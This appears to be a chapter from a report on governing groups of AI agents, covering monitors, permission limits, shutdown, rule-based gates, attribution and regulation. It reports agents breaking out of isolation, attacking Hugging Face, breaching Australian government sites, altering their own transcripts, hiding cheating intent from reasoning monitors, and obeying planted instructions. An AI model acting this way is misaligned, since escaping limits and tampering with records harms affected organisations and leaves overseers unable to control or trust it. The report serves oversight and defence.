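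These figures measure agreement with other AI models. Three models voted on the correct label for each transcript, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison. If all three made the same mistake, the test couldn't detect it. An accuracy of 94% would also be far too low for the company with 10 million actions a day. If the monitor were wrong about even 5% of harmless actions, it would raise half a million false alarms a day.

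When the researchers gave agents the failed formulas and let them try again, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. But this also means agents become very good at satisfying whatever somebody wrote down, even if it leaves out something important.

Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the two jobs they left to language models, splitting up the request and extracting the facts. Some requirements can't be split up without losing their meaning. Software can check that a letter to the supplier gives the right amount, but not that its tone will preserve the relationship. Nor can a formula settle whether a bank's agent treated a client fairly. A company can formalise parts of such a judgement, but somebody still has to make the rest.

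### Monitors that share the agent's mistakes

A monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* warns that agents built on the same model and context may fail in the same way, and the same applies to a monitor built on that model. Suppose the cafés' agent misreads one delivery note in 20, and so does the monitor that checks it. If each errs with probability $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that both misread the same note is

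$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the agent's and the monitor's errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), 25 mistakes in 10,000 invoices get past the monitor. With a correlation of 0.5, about 260 do. If the two always make mistakes on the same invoices, all 500 of the agent's mistakes get through.

Apollo addresses this by mixing models from different companies. It has found that GPT models tend to be too suspicious and that Claude models can trust their own reasoning too much. By default, though, Watcher uses a Claude model for the final decision, so when it monitors Claude Code, the agent and the model making that decision come from the same family. Customers can change this setting. Models from different companies may also have learned from much of the same text, so mixing them probably reduces shared errors without eliminating them. The fixed rules and the graph check don't have this weakness because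 they don't use a model.

### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Monitors work better when agents reason in words that others can follow. OpenAI (2025) reported that reading models' reasoning let it detect agents subverting tests, deceiving users or giving up on hard problems. Apollo found that its monitor did noticeably worse without the agent's own messages.

This advantage is easy to lose. When OpenAI trained models not to have "bad thoughts", such as plans to cheat, most of the cheating continued and the models learned to hide their intent. A company that trains away a worrying thought may therefore remove it from the transcript the monitor reads without changing the behaviour.

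OpenAI now plans to use models that identify and discourage misaligned behaviour throughout its reinforcement learning. If those models penalise what agents write in their reasoning, the earlier finding suggests the reasoning will become less informative. Penalising only actions affects the reasoning less directly. Text can also become harder to read even when agents aren't trying to hide anything, for instance when training rewards brevity, as it did in Jha and colleagues' experiment.

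Even readable reasoning can mislead. One known failure that Syed and colleagues list is an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Solicitors Journal adds that, in legal terms, a system's explanation isn't independent evidence merely because it appears in an audit log. Reasoning is most useful for deciding what to investigate. A monitor that finds a sentence like "we're attacking third-party HF", which one agent wrote in July, has good reason to check what the agent did. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

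### What it costs to watch everything

Checking in stages has made monitoring much cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's filters for harmful content once added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what looked risky. Monitoring can also slow the agent. Watcher's standard version delays it by 6% to 8%, which would matter more in trading than in programming.

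Reading many transcripts closely and together costs far more. METR (2026) used roughly $300 of model credits per transcript to investigate the July incident. That covered repeated searches and analysis, so it gives an idea of what a thorough look at a group can cost, rather than routine monitoring.

Storage is a further expense, and Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to match the detail of their logs to the risk. An agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. They point to network security, where companies often record only one data packet in 1,000. That works for an attack that sends thousands of packets, but would fail for rare, single actions. If 10 of the day's actions are harmful, a sample of one action in 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including any of them. Sampling can help a company estimate how often its agents make common mistakes,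 but every irreversible payment needs a check.

### Network logs

Logs of network traffic and account use avoid the readability problem because they record what a machine connected to, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. There is a good case for prioritizing these logs after July, since security tools produced both the June alert that Axios counts among OpenAI's missed warnings and the alarm that led to the discovery.

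But OpenAI reports no alarm on 11 July, when the agents broke in. They had found a way to make the package store send requests to the internet for them. The store was allowed to go online to download software, so an attack could have looked like a download in a log that recorded only which machine had made a connection. Logs also show little about what a connection is for. A connection to the cafés' bank looks the same whether the agent pays £1,000 or £1,200.

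OpenAI is expanding both kinds of monitoring. Its new network controls look for intrusions, data leaving the company and unusual volumes of traffic. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. Normal work never sets off a tripwire, so nearly every alarm is worth a person's time, as is an arrow between agents that should be isolated.

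## Limits that hold when nobody is watching

Monitors and tripwires raise alarms that someone must respond to in time. Other controls take effect automatically, such as trading halts in stock markets. A £1,000 payment limit would have worked the same way in the coffee swarm. But someone has to set these limits before knowing what the agents will need to do, and a limit that is too tight blocks legitimate work.

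### Permissions that shrink

When an agent delegates part of a job, it may also pass on its powers. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent receive only the permissions its own task requires, and never more than the agent above it holds. If $P_1$ is the orchestrator's set of permissions, and $P_2$ and $P_3$ belong to agents one and two levels below it, then

$$P_3 \subseteq P_2 \subseteq P_1$$

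Giving each agent only the access its task needs limits the damage when it makes a mistake or obeys malicious text. An agent that can only read delivery notes can't pay anyone, even if it misreads them. But work stalls whenever an agent meets something nobody planned for and has to ask for more access.

The rule isn't enough for money and other things that agents use up. Suppose the café chain's orchestrator may spend £5,000 and gives ten sub-agents the same limit. No sub-agent has more authority than the orchestrator, but together they could spend £50,000. Each sub-agent's budget $b_i$ therefore has to come out of the orchestrator's own budget $B$:

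$$\sum_i b_i \leq B$$

An agent can also get round its limits by asking another agent to do something that only the second agent is allowed to do. Security engineers call it the *confused deputy* problem when the second agent treats such a request as authorised. Language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

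The remedy is for software to check permissions immediately before every privileged action, such as a payment or deletion. It confirms that the principal's current permissions cover the action, without relying on another agent's claim that they do. Reid and colleagues show why the timing matters. In their example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another company, the buyer must contest the deal through the marketplace's dispute process.

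Each check adds a short delay and makes the agents depend on the service that answers it. If that service fails, either all privileged work stops or actions go through unchecked.

### Caps and expiry dates

Caps limit how many agents can run, how much they can spend and how often they can use a service. They stop runaway growth, but only if they cover the whole system. If every agent may start ten others, an orchestrator with three levels of agents below it can end up with

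$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$$

agents in the system, itself included, without any of them breaking its own limit.

Sharing one cap among many agents causes a different problem. Reid and colleagues describe a team with a daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever it helps, so the credits run out early and even the agents that used very few have to stop. In GovSim, a set of simulations about shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, language models with neutral instructions quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although they could have used it sustainably. Individual quotas prevent this, but they leave some credits unused while other agents wait.

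A spending cap limits the size of a loss without improving the decisions behind it. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. It would probably have lost more with a larger budget.

Cooperation can also weaken caps on individual agents. OpenAI had given each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face a budget for a separate task, but the agents used those budgets for a shared purpose by recruiting volunteers.

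An expiry date ends an agent, or its permission to act, at a set time unless something renews it. It works on sub-agents that keep running after their orchestrator has stopped, even when nobody knows they exist. Shorter periods take effect sooner but interrupt long jobs and require more renewals.

Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, tested permissions that expired after ten seconds unless a group of four coordinating programs renewed them. The agents holding these permissions ran physics simulations. When Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, renewals stopped, and all 16 agents and their running simulations paused within eight seconds. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted. In another trial, the hardware device that signed the renewals couldn't keep up, so eight processes paused for about a second even though nothing was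 wrong with them.

### One delegation through three levels

Suppose the cafés' manager starts an orchestrator at 10:00 to settle the month's invoices. It starts a coffee agent, which starts two agents of its own.

| Agent | May read | May pay | May start | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: orchestrator | All suppliers' invoices, orders and delivery notes | Approved suppliers, £5,000 in total | 8 agents, at all levels | 17:00 |
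| Level 2: coffee agent | The coffee supplier's records | The coffee supplier, £1,200 in total | 2 agents | 11:00 |
| Level 3: records agent | The invoice and delivery note for this order | Nobody | None | 10:15 |
| Level 3: payment agent | The approved payment request | The coffee supplier, once, up to £1,200 | None | 10:15 |

The coffee agent's £1,200 comes out of the orchestrator's £5,000, which leaves £3,800 for the other suppliers. The coffee agent and its two sub-agents also use three of the eight places.

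Suppose the invoice contains the sentence "Pay this in full immediately", and the records agent treats it as an instruction. It can't pay, so it asks the payment agent to pay. The payment tool checks where the request came from, finds that the records agent has no authority to order payments, and refuses. If the same sentence had misled the coffee agent, the £1,200 payment would have passed every check and gone through. The permissions would still have prevented a payment of £12,000 or a transfer to a stranger's account.

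At 10:05 the manager hears about the short delivery and stops the orchestrator:

1. The software cancels the orchestrator's permissions. The other three agents' permissions derive from these, so they lapse too.
2. It freezes all four agents before shutting any of them down. Otherwise the coffee agent could start a new payment agent while the stop signal was still on its way.
3. It looks for agents that started just before the freeze, then shuts everything down.
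4. Suppose the payment agent runs on another server and the signal never reaches it. At 10:06 it tries to pay. The payment tool makes a fresh check and refuses, and at 10:15 the agent expires.

If the payment agent had checked its permission only at the start, and that permission had no expiry date, it would have paid £1,200 a minute after the manager thought she had stopped everything.

A stop signal can miss some of the processes it is meant to end. In an early version of Metere's system, the signal reached the agents but not the simulations they had launched, because these ran in a separate session on the computer. Another early version left 15 simulation processes running after their supervising programs had died. The later version freezes the whole family of processes and lists it again before ending it.

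Even a perfect shutdown can't reverse a payment sent at 10:04. It can also leave work half done, for instance if the coffee agent has already told the supplier to expect the money. Pausing the agents preserves their work, but they may act on outdated information when they resume.

### Isolation and delay

Isolation limits which systems and other agents an agent can reach. Reid and colleagues recommend blocking every service that is not on an approved list. Without such a list, an outsider can lead an agent onto a channel nobody supervises. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated this by planting instructions that made an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's Telegram bot.

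An agent restricted to a list of approved services can't use a helpful service that nobody thought to approve. This creates pressure for exceptions, and each one is a possible way out. The package store that OpenAI's test agents shared was one of these exceptions.

Companies can isolate data too. An agent can work with placeholders, such as "customer number", while separate software holds the real values and inserts them only where the recipient has permission to see them. The agent can't leak the real values because it never sees them. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several parties, despite explicit instructions to protect it. The drawback of placeholders is that the agent can't notice when a real value is wrong.

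Staging an action means preparing it now and letting it take effect later. A marketplace might hold every deal for a day before it becomes binding, which would have let the hardware buyer cancel. Inside one organisation, software can save the state of a long task at intervals and return to the last good version. Both methods take time, and going back also loses any good work done since the last save.

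A cooling-off period helps catch a bad deal only if a person or program reviews the deal before the period ends. Delays can also reduce sudden swings in demand, even without a reviewer. Suppose thousands of shopping agents look for the cheapest insurer. When one insurer cuts its price slightly, they all switch to it. It responds to the rush by raising its price, and they all move to the next one. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the switch slows this cycle and gives the insurers time to adjust.

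### A gate that works by rules

A gate checks an agent's command before the computer runs it. Metere's gate compares the text of the command with a written policy and refuses anything it can't fully interpret. It doesn't use a language model, because an attacker who had manipulated an agent into requesting a command might also manipulate a model into approving it. The policy and the command determine the decision, so an auditor can reproduce it later.

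In the experiment, published in October 2026, 16 agents running on the same small model each had to measure the pressure of a simulated fluid at a different temperature. The policy let them launch one simulation program, using one process at a time. Metere planted forbidden orders for four of the agents, two in notes they had to read and two in their task instructions. The orders were to launch a job with 64 processes and to submit another that would archive the user's home directory.

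Three of the four agents obeyed, and one tried again after a refusal. The gate denied all 5 of these launches and allowed all 20 legitimate ones. Over five runs, it denied 24 planted launches and allowed 108 legitimate ones.

The evidence is weaker than the count of 24 suggests, because the planted text always contained the same two orders, and a gate that works by fixed rules will keep refusing the same command. No attacker adjusted the orders to find a gap in the policy. Metere, the paper's only author, works for Enclawed, which develops the system, and all the tests ran on one computer. Still, the gate worked without relying on the agents, which offered little protection against the planted orders.

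It also did not make their answers correct. Only 5 of the 16 agents reported the correct pressure to within 1%. Two gave a sum instead of an average, one reported zero because its search found nothing, and several reported nothing. In an earlier run with less exact instructions, 12 agents ran the simulation with its default settings and labelled the results with their assigned temperatures. Metere found these errors by recalculating the answers from the simulation's own logs.

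All of these wrong results came from launches the policy allowed. A similar gate at the café chain would block a payment to an unknown account but allow a £1,200 payment to an approved supplier if the limit was higher.

A gate like this blocks harmless commands it can't interpret. Supervising the processes as they ran also added about three seconds to each job. That was a fifth of the running time of a 12.6-second test, but would be less than 0.1% of an hour-long job.

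### From one organisation to the open internet

All the limits so far are easiest to enforce when one organisation owns every agent. Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls everything. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do, or as two countries' regulators and air traffic controllers do for international flights. An *open environment*, such as Moltbook, has no central authority.

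An organisation can change tier without noticing. If a customer sends a personal agent to a company's help desk, the company's system now includes an agent it doesn't control.

| Limit | One organisation | Several under common rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking permissions | Cover every agent | Cover other firms' agents only if the rules require it | Cover the firm's own agents |
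| Fresh checks | Use one record of permissions | Need shared identities and definitions | Work for the firm's own tools, but often can't confirm a stranger's authority |
| Caps | Cover the whole system | The platform can set quotas for everyone | Cover the firm's own agents, and nobody can count the rest |
| Expiry dates | Cover every agent | Can be part of the common rules | Cover the firm's own agents and any credentials it issues |
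| Shutdown | Can reach every sub-agent | Stops at the firm's boundary, though the platform can suspend others | Reaches the firm's own agents, unless copies have spread elsewhere |
| Isolation | Can surround the whole system | Can confine agents to the platform's channels | Can only restrict what the firm's own agents reach |
| Reversal | The firm can restore a saved state | Depends on cooling-off periods and disputes | Depends on the other side or the courts |

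Common rules replace some of the control a firm loses when it deals with others. A marketplace can make both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before a deal becomes binding. It can also define words such as "deadline" and "authorised", which two companies might otherwise use differently. If a market-wide limit triggers a pause, Reid and colleagues advise keeping the exact trigger secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below it, though this secrecy also makes it harder for honest participants to plan around the limit.

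On the open internet, even a simple cap on each participant can fail, because one party can register many agents and present them as independent. A firm can cancel an agent's credential, but it has no reliable way to tell everyone who might still accept it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this risk but work poorly for long-running agents. When a failure spreads across several platforms, no single operator can halt it, and it isn't clear what legal protection an operator would have for trying.

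A firm can always restrict its own agents to a short list of actions and standard answers, and treat everything an unknown agent sends as untrusted. This makes the firm's agents safer but much less useful, since they can't adapt to requests outside the list. The alternative is to join voluntary identity and reputation schemes, but Reid and colleagues describe these as largely immature.

### Markets built for agents

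Another approach is to design the environment where agents interact. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), starts from the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. The paper argues that AGI may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has general ability. Limits on each agent's abilities could then fail to limit what the group can do.

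*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes "sandbox economies", in which agents trade with one another under market rules, backed by audits, reputation records and oversight. Such economies can be designed or can arise without anyone planning them, and either kind may be sealed off completely or let some things through. One reason to design one is that agents may otherwise build their own.

In a partly open sandbox, the cafés' agent could negotiate with agents from ten suppliers, but only the final order would leave the sandbox. Software could check that order much more thoroughly than all the messages that led to it.

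Inside the sandbox, prices could work as limits. At a penny per message, the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents sent while working on the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost £27,000. That might make a small firm's agents send fewer messages, but it would hardly have mattered in a project that cost millions of dollars. Dangerous actions would still need bans, because prices are better at discouraging waste than at stopping a wealthy participant.

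Safety rules can also drive careful participants away. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that if certification makes an agent slower and more expensive to run, it may lose business to less regulated agents. Preventing this would require keeping uncertified agents out of the market or making certification valuable enough to cover its cost. Reid and colleagues also cite evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals, and the concern that these agents could spend the profits on computing power that makes them even more capable.

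Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching the graph of agents' interactions for concentrations of ability, to catch a group that is becoming too capable. A sandbox's operator might be able to draw such a graph, but nobody can do so on the open internet. The boundary is the weakest point of the scheme, as it was in OpenAI's tests. If agents find an unplanned way to communicate or pay one another, they can operate outside the market's rules.

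### Not running what no one can supervise

The strictest limit is to leave some systems switched off. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued for this limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), before the company became the victim of such agents. They arrange AI systems on a scale. At the bottom, a model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses tools and then whole sequences of steps. At the top, it writes and runs new code without limits set by people.

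They mainly argue that the risks to people grow with each piece of control a person gives up. An agent with wider access can expose more private data, act on more false information and do more damage if someone hijacks it. They object to the last step, where people can no longer refuse an action, but not to every agent, since those lower on the scale can bring real benefits while people keep some control.

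One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by comparing several warning systems. The example supports keeping a person in charge, but it also shows that the person needs an independent source of information and enough time to consult it. An approval button in the coffee swarm wouldn't have given the manager such a source.

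The position is harder to apply to agents that write and run code in a secure environment, as many coding agents do. Whether such an agent is "fully autonomous" depends on how well its limits hold. OpenAI's test agents, for example, seemed isolated but then found the package store.

In August 2026 AI companies began applying a temporary version of this limit to themselves. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September post, says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

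OpenAI paused work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models when tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition the company itself will judge. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

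A company that pauses alone may fall behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore called in September for companies to coordinate the pace of development, for outside evaluators to work inside them, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic's own rules show how strong the competitive pressure is. In February, according to Semafor, the company dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

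Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested a few days after Amodei's call that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. On this view, each company can hold back a system that isn't ready while work continues on those that are. A general slowdown would also delay useful results, such as new mathematics, and might mostly restrain the companies that were already careful. President Trump has likewise said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

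Meta's delay suggests that a company will sometimes hold back a product without outside pressure. But leaving the decision to each company works only if the company recognises the danger. OpenAI did not in early July, when it treated the agents' takeover of the package store as a software fault and approved a restart.

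## Who is accountable for what a group of agents does

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, looking for answers during a test, got into non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August, while reviewing old training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed the Australian government at a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach two weeks later. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

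The government heard about the breach 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least ten of those days. Kwon said the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI says its agents saw no personal health records. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reported that the agents had breached at least four Australian government websites, and by the hearing the count was at least five. The government may have been slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts revealing "delays and worries in Canberra".

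After any such event, people need to know which agents caused the outcome and which principal must answer for it by explaining, repairing or paying. The first is a question of fact that may be answerable from good records, and the second is a question of law and ethics. *Attribution* means tracing an outcome to the agents and, through them, the principals that caused it. In the Medicare case, nobody disputes that OpenAI must answer for what happened, but outsiders depend on OpenAI for nearly everything they know about what its agents did. The café chain owned the entire coffee swarm, so it must answer for the £1,200 payment, but it is hard to say which instance caused the payment.

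### Finding the agents that caused it

The simplest reason attribution fails is that the records are incomplete. Agents altered about 7% of the July transcripts. METR argues, in a post listed in its *Updates* (2026), that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Even intact records can be too large to search quickly. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data from tests going back to November 2025. Its models do much of the reading, on around 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By the October hearing, the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

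With complete records, an investigator still has to find the step that mattered. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test of this called Who&When. They take a failed run $\tau$ and a mistake in it by agent $i$ at step $t$. They then imagine the same run with that mistake corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to follow from the correction. If $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the mistake is a *decisive error* when

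$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

where $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the corrected run. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest one counts.

The test contains 184 failures by 127 agent teams, which were trying to answer practical questions by browsing the web and reading files. Software designed all the teams except Magentic-One, the five-agent system whose messages about presidents' birthplaces were hard to follow. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, although the software-designed teams never took more than ten steps. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion, so the answer key contains some judgement.

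Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having GPT-4o read the logs of the failures. The table shows average accuracy, calculated from their detailed results.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read step by step and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Keep choosing the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |

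The paper's main figures, 53.5% accuracy at naming the agent and 14.2% at naming the step, come from different methods. A model that reads the whole log at once can compare the agents but tends to miss the exact step when the log is long. Reading the log in order helps with finding the step, although 14.2% is barely better than guessing. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at naming the step fell almost to zero. The more advanced reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were not consistently better.

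The results are more useful for narrowing a search. On Magentic-One's failures, the model that read the whole log picked a step within five of the correct step 43% of the time. Across many failures, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. An engineer could use that result to decide what to repair, but a court could not use it to decide who caused a particular loss.

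Later methods do better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model propose a correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. It reports finding the right step in 47% of failures by the software-designed teams and 29% of those by Magentic-One. Current models may improve on that, but the problem is easier in Who&When than in a swarm because Who&When assumes that exactly one agent acts at a time, so each failure has a single log in a known order. The agents in July acted simultaneously, and investigators had to reconstruct when many of the events happened.

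Sometimes no single step is decisive. Suppose agents at ten of the chain's cafés each order 20 bags of coffee for a shared storeroom that holds 100. Together the orders overfill the storeroom, but cancelling any one of them would still leave 180 bags.

Which agent is to blame for the £1,200 payment depends on what the investigator thinks each agent ought to have done. The payment looks like the decisive error, because the chain would have paid the right amount if the fourth instance had waited for the delivery note. But the fourth instance would probably also have waited if the first had added "delivery not yet checked" to its note. If that omission counts as a mistake, the first instance is to blame under the rule about the earliest error, even though its note was true. A better explanation is that somebody set up the system so that any instance could pay on the basis of two notes.

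### Identifiers, logs and named owners

Most proposals for better attribution begin with an identifier for each agent. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. IMDA's framework recommends tying an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department.

Each instance in a group needs its own identifier. If fifty instances of the invoice agent share one login, a log entry reading "invoice agent paid £1,200" doesn't show which of them did it. A useful entry would record that instance 4, which the finance manager owns, started at 10:02, read two notes on the board and paid the supplier at 10:06. With entries like this for every instance, a reviewer could find out in minutes which instance paid, and that none had read the delivery note.

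The identifier also has to be hard to lose and hard for another agent to use. In July agents chose their own names on the message board, and one posted under another's name by mistake. When agents work across organisations, the receiving organisation must be able to verify the identifier. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure that is still missing. Identifiers also raise a privacy problem, since a log of everything an agent read will contain customers' and suppliers' information.

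In the Medicare case, if OpenAI's network had attached an identifier to every outgoing request, the agency that runs Medicare could have traced the visitor as soon as it noticed the access. But someone there would still have had to notice it. Identifiers also work less well on agents that exceed their limits, because an agent that finds an unplanned route to the internet may avoid the system that attaches the identifier.

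A company should also decide before a run who may stop it, who receives the alarms and who tells outsiders if something goes wrong. OpenAI seems to have had no good plan for telling outsiders, since it wrote to a public address. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned to notify people even with partial information and to go through the right channels.

Naming an owner for each instance can still leave nobody responsible for the result. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that no major governance framework connects what users ask for in ordinary language, the individual operations that software permits, and the consequences that follow. The cafés' manager asks the agents to "sort out the coffee invoice", and the software permits a payment under a limit. If the agents then overpay, neither the manager nor the software has authorised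 the overpayment. The chain therefore needs an owner for the whole job, who answers for what the instances do together.

### Many hands and the nearest human

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In a group of AI agents, some of the contributors can't be blamed or punished in any ordinary sense. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*, because their makers and operators may not be able to predict what they do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control.

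In practice, blame for a failure often falls on the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator may take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

The safety driver and the company were both at fault when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention when they monitor an automated system.

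The cafés' manager could end up in the same position. If she approves the £1,200 after seeing two notes that agree, the records will show a human decision. It would be fairer to hold her responsible only for what she had the information, time and authority to prevent. Whoever chose the number of agents, their permissions and the size of her queue is responsible for the rest. That person may not have been able to predict the exact failure either, but could foresee that some payments would be wrong and chose to run the system anyway. This closes much of the responsibility gap without assuming that anyone could control every agent.

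### What the law requires

When one company runs all the agents, a court may not need to know which of them caused the harm. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about fares from its website's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning would make the café chain responsible for its swarm. But if the supplier's agent had contributed to the overpayment, each company could blame the other's agent, and the logs would be important evidence.

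The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies before any harm occurs. Three of its articles bear most directly on supervision:

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | The system must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | The provider | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
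| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most systems, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties cover only "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. These articles would probably cover a group of agents that screens job applicants, but not the coffee swarm.

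It mainly criticizes the Act for treating an AI system as a product with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and distinct roles for the companies involved. An agent can acquire new tools or start working with another company's agents after the provider has assessed it. The Act relies on providers to tell deployers what they need to know, but a provider may not know what its agent will encounter. Enforcement is also split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and this split could delay action against a system that involves both.

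Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which a voluntary code of practice explains in detail. Under the code, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI took at least twice as long to tell Australia, where the code doesn't apply.

Singapore's framework covers agents specifically, but it is guidance, not law, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty under the framework itself. It advises organisations to limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and inform users of their own responsibilities. Under the framework, a company should divide these responsibilities among its own staff and its suppliers before it deploys an agent. This approach suits groups of agents better than a rule about one finished product.

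Financial regulators have long held named people responsible for automated systems. In 2021 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) advised its members to consider requiring firms to put designated senior managers in charge of overseeing how they develop, test, use and monitor AI. This would identify who must explain a failure within one firm. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned that firms relying on the same models and data might begin to trade, lend and set prices in similar ways. If that caused a crash, every firm could have a responsible manager without any of them having made a decisive error. Neither body's text is binding on firms.

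President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company keeps complete logs and names an owner for each run. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it gives a victim no new right to see those logs.

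Australia has no dedicated law for such incidents either. The government is examining whether the Medicare breach broke existing laws and is considering making it mandatory to report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI says it would welcome that requirement. Computer-crime laws often require intent, and OpenAI says the breach was accidental, but a duty to report would apply regardless of intent.

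### Whether a person can oversee a group

Article 14 describes in some detail what an overseer must be able to do. Suppose a company uses 200 agents to screen job applications. Some read the applications, some check references, and some rank the candidates.

The overseer must be able to stop the system safely. This is possible if the company owns every agent, because software can then freeze them all and hold any letters they have prepared. The overseer must also be able to override a result, which they can do if rejections don't go out immediately.

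Monitoring the system and detecting anomalies is harder. Nobody could read 200 transcripts as they grow, but a person could watch a few informative measurements, such as the share of applicants rejected from each age group. These would show a sudden change, but if two agents each recorded half of one candidate's job history, the measurements probably wouldn't reveal the mistake.

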